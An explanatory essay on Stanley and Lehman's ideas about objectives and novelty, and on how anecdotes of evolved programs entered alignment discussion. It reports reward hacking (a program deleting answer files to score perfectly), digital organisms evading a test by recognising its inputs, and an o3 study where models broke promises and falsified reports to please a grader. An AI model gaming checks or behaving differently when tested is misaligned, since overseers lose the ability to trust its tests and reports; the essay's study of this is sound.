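It is much harder to find a decision that the book changed. In *How Chasing After Nothing Accelerates Innovation*, Phil Watson (2018) related the book to his work at X, a company that develops ambitious new technologies, where he led a team that looked for the company's next big project. He wrote that the team used failed ideas as starting points for new ones and worked out the plan along the way, but he did not name anything it did differently because of the book. The team also tried to drop unpromising ideas as soon as possible, which is somewhat at odds with the book, because a stepping stone may look unpromising at first.

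Kanjun Qiu told Lehman that she and Josh Albrecht had used novelty search after changing their company's direction. She said it had been extremely helpful because a new company has to discover its objective. Her account concerns a real business, but she did not describe a specific decision that novelty search changed, and the company works on AI.

None of these reviewers, interviewers and managers names a funder or school that changed its rules because of the book, though Hersh hoped it could change funding policies.

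### Does the argument hold outside the maze?

De Vladar thought the ideas were "largely one-sided and exaggerated" in going from a simple computer model to big social issues, and he found the proposed solutions a bit simplistic, but he still believed Stanley and Lehman were largely right. He had tried the model himself, setting out to breed a flower on Picbreeder. He ignored every other picture that caught his eye and gave up after more than two hundred clicks.

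Lehman told Qiu and Albrecht that the crux of the maze analogy is whether the problems people care about have dead ends like those of a deceptive maze. He thinks many ambitious ones do. The support for this comes from historical examples, since nobody can rerun the history of computing 40 times as he and Stanley reran the maze.

Even the maze supports a weaker lesson than the book's title suggests. The York reviewer describes walking straight towards the exit as a greedy algorithm, one that accepts only steps that bring it closer, and notes that better algorithms balance this with exploration. A commenter on an online review, *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, suggested A*, a standard route-finding method. A* uses the estimated distance to the goal but also keeps a list of places it has not yet explored, so a dead end slows it down without trapping it.

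Greenberg raised a similar point, and Lehman replied that the evolutionary algorithm in the maze experiments was already meant to search globally, but got stuck because its only information about each robot was how well it had done. That is a good answer for this kind of algorithm, but for institutions it suggests something milder than giving up objectives. A research agency could keep its goal if it also funded some work that brought the goal no closer.

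Greenberg also objected that most new things are pointless, such as random combinations of words from a dictionary. Lehman agreed that a program needs a well-chosen behaviour description. People are supposed to have a much richer sense of what is interesting, and the book's advice relies on it. But the maze experiments did not test that sense, because a formula decided what counted as novel. Picbreeder did use human judgment, but a wrong turn there costs a few clicks, while a wrong turn in research can cost years. (De Vladar and Greenberg do not make this last objection, but it seems at least as serious as the ones they do make.)

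*Review Essay* defends the book against an apparent counterexample, the Moon landing, by arguing that NASA could break many of the steps down into engineering problems, despite significant unknowns. Nobody could have done this in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people at the Moon from a giant cannon. The reviewer isn't quoting the authors here, but the defence fits Lehman's idea of striking distance.

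However, if this defence counts every planned success as having been within reach, no success could count against the theory. De Vladar similarly complains that the book is hard to argue against because there are always stepping stones of some kind. The theory would be easier to test if people judged beforehand how close a goal was, for instance by asking whether planners can list the missing steps and have some idea how to take each one. Lehman grants that this is difficult. He pointed out to Cahn that many early smartphones failed before the iPhone succeeded, and he thought it unclear whether AI was close to human-level intelligence or still needed fundamental advances. Still, the Moon landing shows that people can plan some great things once the groundwork exists.

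Another problem is that Lehman's examples are chosen in hindsight. They include rock and roll, which nobody set out to invent, penicillin, which was discovered by accident, and the vacuum tubes in early computers, which engineers had developed for other purposes. Plenty of other unplanned work led nowhere, and nobody tells stories about it. In the maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley counted the failures of both methods. Without a similar count, the historical examples show that undirected work can lead to great things, but not that it does so more often than directed work. None of the critics named here puts the objection in quite this form.

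These examples also involved more planning than first appears. The people who put vacuum tubes into radios wanted to detect signals, and a team led by Howard Florey did much of the work of turning Alexander Fleming's chance discovery of penicillin into a usable drug. So the examples fit a society in which many people pursue different, fairly modest goals and build on each other's results. Lehman similarly described innovation to Greenberg as small advances by people with very different incentives. This view seems easier to defend than the book's suggestion, quoted by Hersh, that the best way to achieve greatness may be "to have no objective at all".

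Exploration that is good for society may also be bad for the person doing it. Greenberg compared this to the differing interests of a hive and a bee. Lehman conceded that most startup founders fail, sometimes suffering greatly for it, while everyone else benefits from the few who succeed. He took this as an argument for stronger social support, so that more people could take the risk.

It remains unclear who should decide what is interesting. Lehman told Qiu and Albrecht that somebody could explore ever more intricate ways of moving their left big toe without impressing anyone. In an earlier paper, he and Stanley had proposed that a thing is impressive if an observer can easily see how much effort went into it, as with a backflip. They tested the idea on computer-generated images by asking how rare an image's combination of properties was among random images and how hard it was to reach from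 scratch. But effort is not the same as importance, and Lehman noted that some artists win recognition only after their time and that obscure mathematics sometimes proves useful.

Stanley and Lehman would rather let people disagree about what is interesting than make them agree. According to *Review Essay*, they also answer the worry about junk science by saying that experts can recognise junk without a set of rules. But money is limited, so someone still has to choose. Funding the proposals that divide reviewers is at least a definite rule, though it has a weakness that these critics do not mention. Reviewers can also split over a careless proposal or an old feud, and applicants who knew the rule could write to provoke, which would make disagreement another indicator to game.

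Greenberg asked about discoveries that are both interesting and dangerous, such as nuclear weapons. If everyone follows their own curiosity, somebody may find something society cannot handle. Lehman said he worries deeply about this, that trying to control a creative process may involve an unresolvable tension, and that he does not know what to do about it.

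## How the anecdotes and essays entered alignment discussion

Before Lehman told Greenberg that he did not know how to control a creative process, he had helped publish a collection of anecdotes about small creative processes that escaped their researchers' control. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recorded stories that researchers had mostly shared in talks and at conferences. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 first-hand anecdotes for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers behind the chosen submissions became co-authors. The journal *Artificial Life* published the final version in 2020.

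The anecdotes fall into four groups. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. In the second, evolution exploited a bug in a simulator or game. The third covers good solutions nobody expected, such as the robot that walked on its elbows, and the fourth covers results that resembled biology, such as programs that became parasites of other programs. More than half of the entries belong to the last two groups, so the collection is at least as much a celebration of evolution as a warning about it.

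One of the older warnings came from Karl Sims, who in 1994 bred virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. He had to give the creatures time to topple before the scoring began.

A project on automatic program repair scored programs by how closely their output matched the right answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted those files, and because the scoring code then had nothing to compare, it gave perfect scores to that program and others, even though they were plainly broken.

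Lehman and colleagues themselves linked such cases to AI safety, describing them as concrete examples of what safety researchers call reward hacking. They advised anyone designing an experiment to look for ways an agent could exploit it. They also aimed to persuade biologists that digital evolution is more than "only a simulation".

### Ofria's organisms

Alignment researchers have repeatedly told an anecdote from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. He worked with digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves. The system runs an organism's code faster if it performs certain computing tasks, so that organism copies itself faster.

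Ofria was studying what happens when mutations are very frequent. An organism can then do well by copying itself quickly, or by having code that mutations seldom damage. He wanted to study the benefit of robust code alone, so he tried to stop copying speeds from improving:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment.
2. It measured how fast the mutant copied itself there.
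3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise, which should have been impossible. Ofria eventually realised that he was giving every mutant the same inputs in the test environment, while the inputs in the main environment varied. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they met the test inputs. Mutants that did this passed the test because they were no faster than their parents, and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

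This behavior could evolve without any organism understanding the test. A mutation that happened to halt copying in response to the test inputs protected organisms from deletion if they later evolved to copy faster. The system deleted faster organisms that lacked such protection, so the test selected for organisms that could pass it without being slow outside it.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising because some organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still gain speed from them afterwards.

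Repeating the test would have helped only up to a point. An organism that did the task half the time would have about a one in a thousand chance of looking slow in all ten independent tests (0.5¹⁰). One that did the task one time in twenty would look slow in all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), though it would gain a smaller advantage.

Ofria solved the problem by monitoring the population itself, tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Doing the same for a deployed AI system is much harder, because its harmful actions may be difficult to recognise or undo.

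### How the story changed in the retelling

In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) connected Ofria's organisms to the "treacherous turn" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about, in which an unfriendly AI behaves well during testing because it understands that this will get it released, then shows its real aims once nobody can stop it. Some people had told Muehlhauser that this was unrealistic, and he replied that it had already happened at least once, twenty years earlier. He learned of the story from Carl Shulman, who had noticed it in a Chinese social media post and then found it in the 2018 collection.

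Muehlhauser's definition is broader than Bostrom's scenario. It requires only that a system learns to detect testing, hides its undesired properties during the test and shows them afterwards. Ofria's organisms fit this definition in the first version of the experiment. They fit it less well after he randomised the inputs, because they could no longer detect the test and were in effect taking a chance on passing it. They also had no understanding of what they were doing, and they harmed only an experiment.

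Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) put the case under the heading "Cheating the safety test" in *AI Deception*, their survey of deceptive AI systems, and compared it to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests but at other times emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollutants. The survey appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. That May, Endward23 (2024), a reader on a futurology forum, quoted a sentence about the organisms, apparently from a press report, and asked which study it referred to.

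A year later, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, used the case to argue that test results may not show how an AI will behave once people use it. The accounts differ in several ways:

| Account | Who ran the experiment | Purpose of the test | What the organisms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | Ofria | To keep copying speeds from improving, so that he could study robustness to mutation | Evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying, in effect "playing dead" |
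| Muehlhauser | Ofria | To limit copying speed | The same, as an example of a treacherous turn |
| Park and colleagues | Lehman and colleagues | A safety test to eliminate fast copiers | Learned to disguise their speed |
| Report quoted by Endward23 | Not named | To eliminate fast copiers | "Played dead" in order to trick the test |
| Kovařík and colleagues | Claus Wilke, Ofria and three others | To avoid fast copiers | Evolved to copy quickly except in the test |

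Park and colleagues described the collection's editors as the experimenters, which credits Lehman with Ofria's work. Calling the procedure a safety test is more misleading, because it suggests that someone had built a defence against dangerous AI and the AI evaded it. Ofria had built an experimental control and had no reason to expect anything to evade it. The mechanism is still relevant to safety tests, but the case provides little evidence about how well a test designed with evasion in mind would work.

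Whether the organisms deceived anyone depends on the definition. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and explicitly do not require the system to have beliefs or goals. The label is defensible on that definition, since Ofria was misled for a time. The phrase "in order to trick" goes further because it suggests a plan. Kovařík and colleagues are more careful, comparing such cases to weeds that farmers spare because the weeds have evolved, without any intent, to look like crops. The original authors also used words like "recognize", so later writers did not introduce all of the anthropomorphic language.

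Kovařík and colleagues also explain why evasion matters even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI is misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would misbehave on 1% of tasks. If the AI passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. But this assumes the AI behaves the same way in tests and in use. If a misaligned AI always recognises a test and behaves well in it, the chance stays at 50% after 1,000 passes. A system can break the assumption without being clever, as Ofria's organisms did.

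### From the collection to Krakovna's list

The rest of the collection reached alignment readers soon after it appeared. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, summarised it on the forum LessWrong in *The many ways AIs behave badly*. He stressed that these were things current agents already did, not theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. A commenter replied that they had shared the paper there a month earlier.

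His summary also added intention to the story, describing agents "deliberately crashing other agents" in a tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board. In the original, a neural network could request moves absurdly far away because of how it encoded them. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to store a board large enough to include the move. Evolution selected for this behavior because it won games.

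A note on Armstrong's post directs readers to a central list kept by Victoria ("Vika") Krakovna of DeepMind. Her list of specification gaming examples also drew on collections by Gwern Branwen and others, so Lehman and his co-authors deserve only part of the credit. Krakovna and her colleagues wrote a DeepMind article about specification gaming in 2020. Muehlhauser linked to it a year later, and researchers were still citing it in 2026. Such a list makes the examples easy to find but makes it hard to tell whether a later reader got a story from Lehman's paper, Krakovna or somebody else.

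### What the anecdotes can prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. Ofria's organisms show that selection can produce organisms that behave differently when tested, and the deleted answer files show that a program can get a perfect score by destroying the means of checking it. The Darwin Gödel Machine later did something similar with its logging code.

The anecdotes don't show how often evolution surprises researchers. Lehman and colleagues wrote that the number and variety of examples suggest that surprise is common. But they had asked for surprising stories and chosen the best, and nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researcher wanted. They did propose a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised. The anecdotes are also about evolved programs, most of them small, which differ from today's language models in training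 and abilities.

Better evidence about language models is now available. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. The two motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers separated them.

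They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Each version broke its promise this often:

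| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Unlike the anecdotes, this experiment has a comparison group and gives rates, with about 300 attempts behind each figure in the table. However, the rates apply to a situation designed to tempt the model, and the evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one model family. The invented documents may also have changed more about the models than their beliefs about the grader.

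Ofria's organisms responded to the inputs of a test, while the models responded to beliefs about what was being rewarded. But Højmark and colleagues also had to worry about models recognising a test, which is one reason they trained the beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the prompt. In one example where they stated the preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users.

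### Machine Love

A company that trains its recommendations to keep people watching has, in effect, chosen a fitness function, and Lehman argues in *Machine Love* (2023) that it is a bad one. Many systems are built on the assumption that people's choices reveal what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Taken strictly, this assumption rules out addiction, because anyone who keeps scrolling must prefer to scroll. Lehman cites his book with Stanley here, along with older work on how a measure goes wrong once people optimise it.

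He illustrates the problem with a toy world based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter through safety, belonging and esteem to realising one's potential. A simulated person wanders over a grid, trying to meet their most basic unmet need, and every need slowly returns after it is met. Each useful cell has a salience (how attractive it is) and a replenishment rate (how quickly it satisfies a need). The person returns to the most attractive cell they know for their current need and stays until that need is satisfied or a more basic one becomes pressing.

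In a supportive world, the most attractive cells are also the most satisfying. Lehman then added cells to represent social media, which were very attractive but barely satisfied the need for belonging. The simulated people spent more time on these cells and met fewer needs on average. In one log, the person works for 75 minutes, browses social media for 280, eats for 75 and starts again, without ever getting to higher needs.

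Lehman next let an evolutionary algorithm redesign the supportive world to maximise engagement. Engagement and wellbeing rose together at first, then diverged as the algorithm filled the world with attractive, unsatisfying cells. This is the same pattern as Sims's falling creatures, except that here the algorithm exploits a person. But Lehman had built the gap between attraction and satisfaction into the model, and he calls the results intuitive given the assumptions. The model shows that the argument is coherent, but finding out how often real products work this way would require studies of real users.

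His alternative draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who treated love as a skill that people can learn, with four parts:

- Care is an active concern for another person's life and growth.
- Responsibility means being able and ready to respond, for instance by letting users report that they regret what they watched.
- Respect means wanting people to grow in their own way, which guards against paternalism.
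- Knowledge is an increasingly deep understanding of the person.

Lehman does not want machines to feel love, pretend to feel it or replace human relationships. He would rather have a social network help lonely people find each other than sell them an AI companion. He also suggests that, besides aligning machines with people, researchers could build machines that help people live up to their own aspirations.

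Lehman tested the four parts with an OpenAI language model. Given a summary of a simulated person's day, the model could identify whether that person was flourishing, but it wrongly classified anyone who spent hours on social media as not flourishing. A second version prompted users to describe their experience and could then distinguish people who felt trapped from people who had found a supportive community. Its replies also included claims to be sorry or glad, which Lehman had wanted to avoid.

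A language model also played the users in these conversations, so the test shows that a model given one prompt could recognise characters created with another. Lehman says studies with real people are an important next step.

Lehman also addresses the worry that optimising a measure of love would go wrong just as optimising engagement does. He suggests using several principles instead of one score, checking with users, letting them opt out and offering many competing versions. These safeguards are reasonable, but checking with users means relying on what they report, and the essay starts from the idea that people misjudge what is good for them. Somebody who clicks against their own interests may also describe those interests badly. What people say on reflection is probably a better guide than what they click on impulse, but the simulations can't show how much better.

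In the acknowledgements, Lehman thanks Stanley and Clune for pointing out ethical concerns, and Qiu, Albrecht and the writer Brian Christian, among others, for discussions. People who work on AI therefore talked with Lehman about the idea, but this is weaker evidence of influence than a system or experiment that uses it.

### The unknown unknowns

In January 2025, Lehman, Elliot Meyerson, Stanley and two others returned to evolution in *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds, such as a roll of the dice, from uncertainty that can't be quantified. Lehman and his co-authors argue that machine learning largely neglects this uncertainty, or "unknown unknowns".

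"Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning" mainly criticizes reinforcement learning, which usually trains an agent to maximize its average reward in a specified world. An agent trained this way has no particular reason to prepare for situations outside that world. Lehman and his coauthors doubted that a self-driving car trained only in the United States could start driving in Britain right away, as human visitors do. Evolution has no theory of the future either, yet it has produced species that thrive in places their ancestors never encountered.

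They see this as a reason to study how evolution produces such robustness, for instance by keeping many different lineages going at once. This naturally extends Lehman's earlier work, since a varied population is more likely to contain something that suits a problem nobody foresaw. But evolution produces robustness through enormous numbers of failures, and most species that ever lived are extinct. A designer could accept so many failures in a simulation, but not among AI systems that people already depend on.
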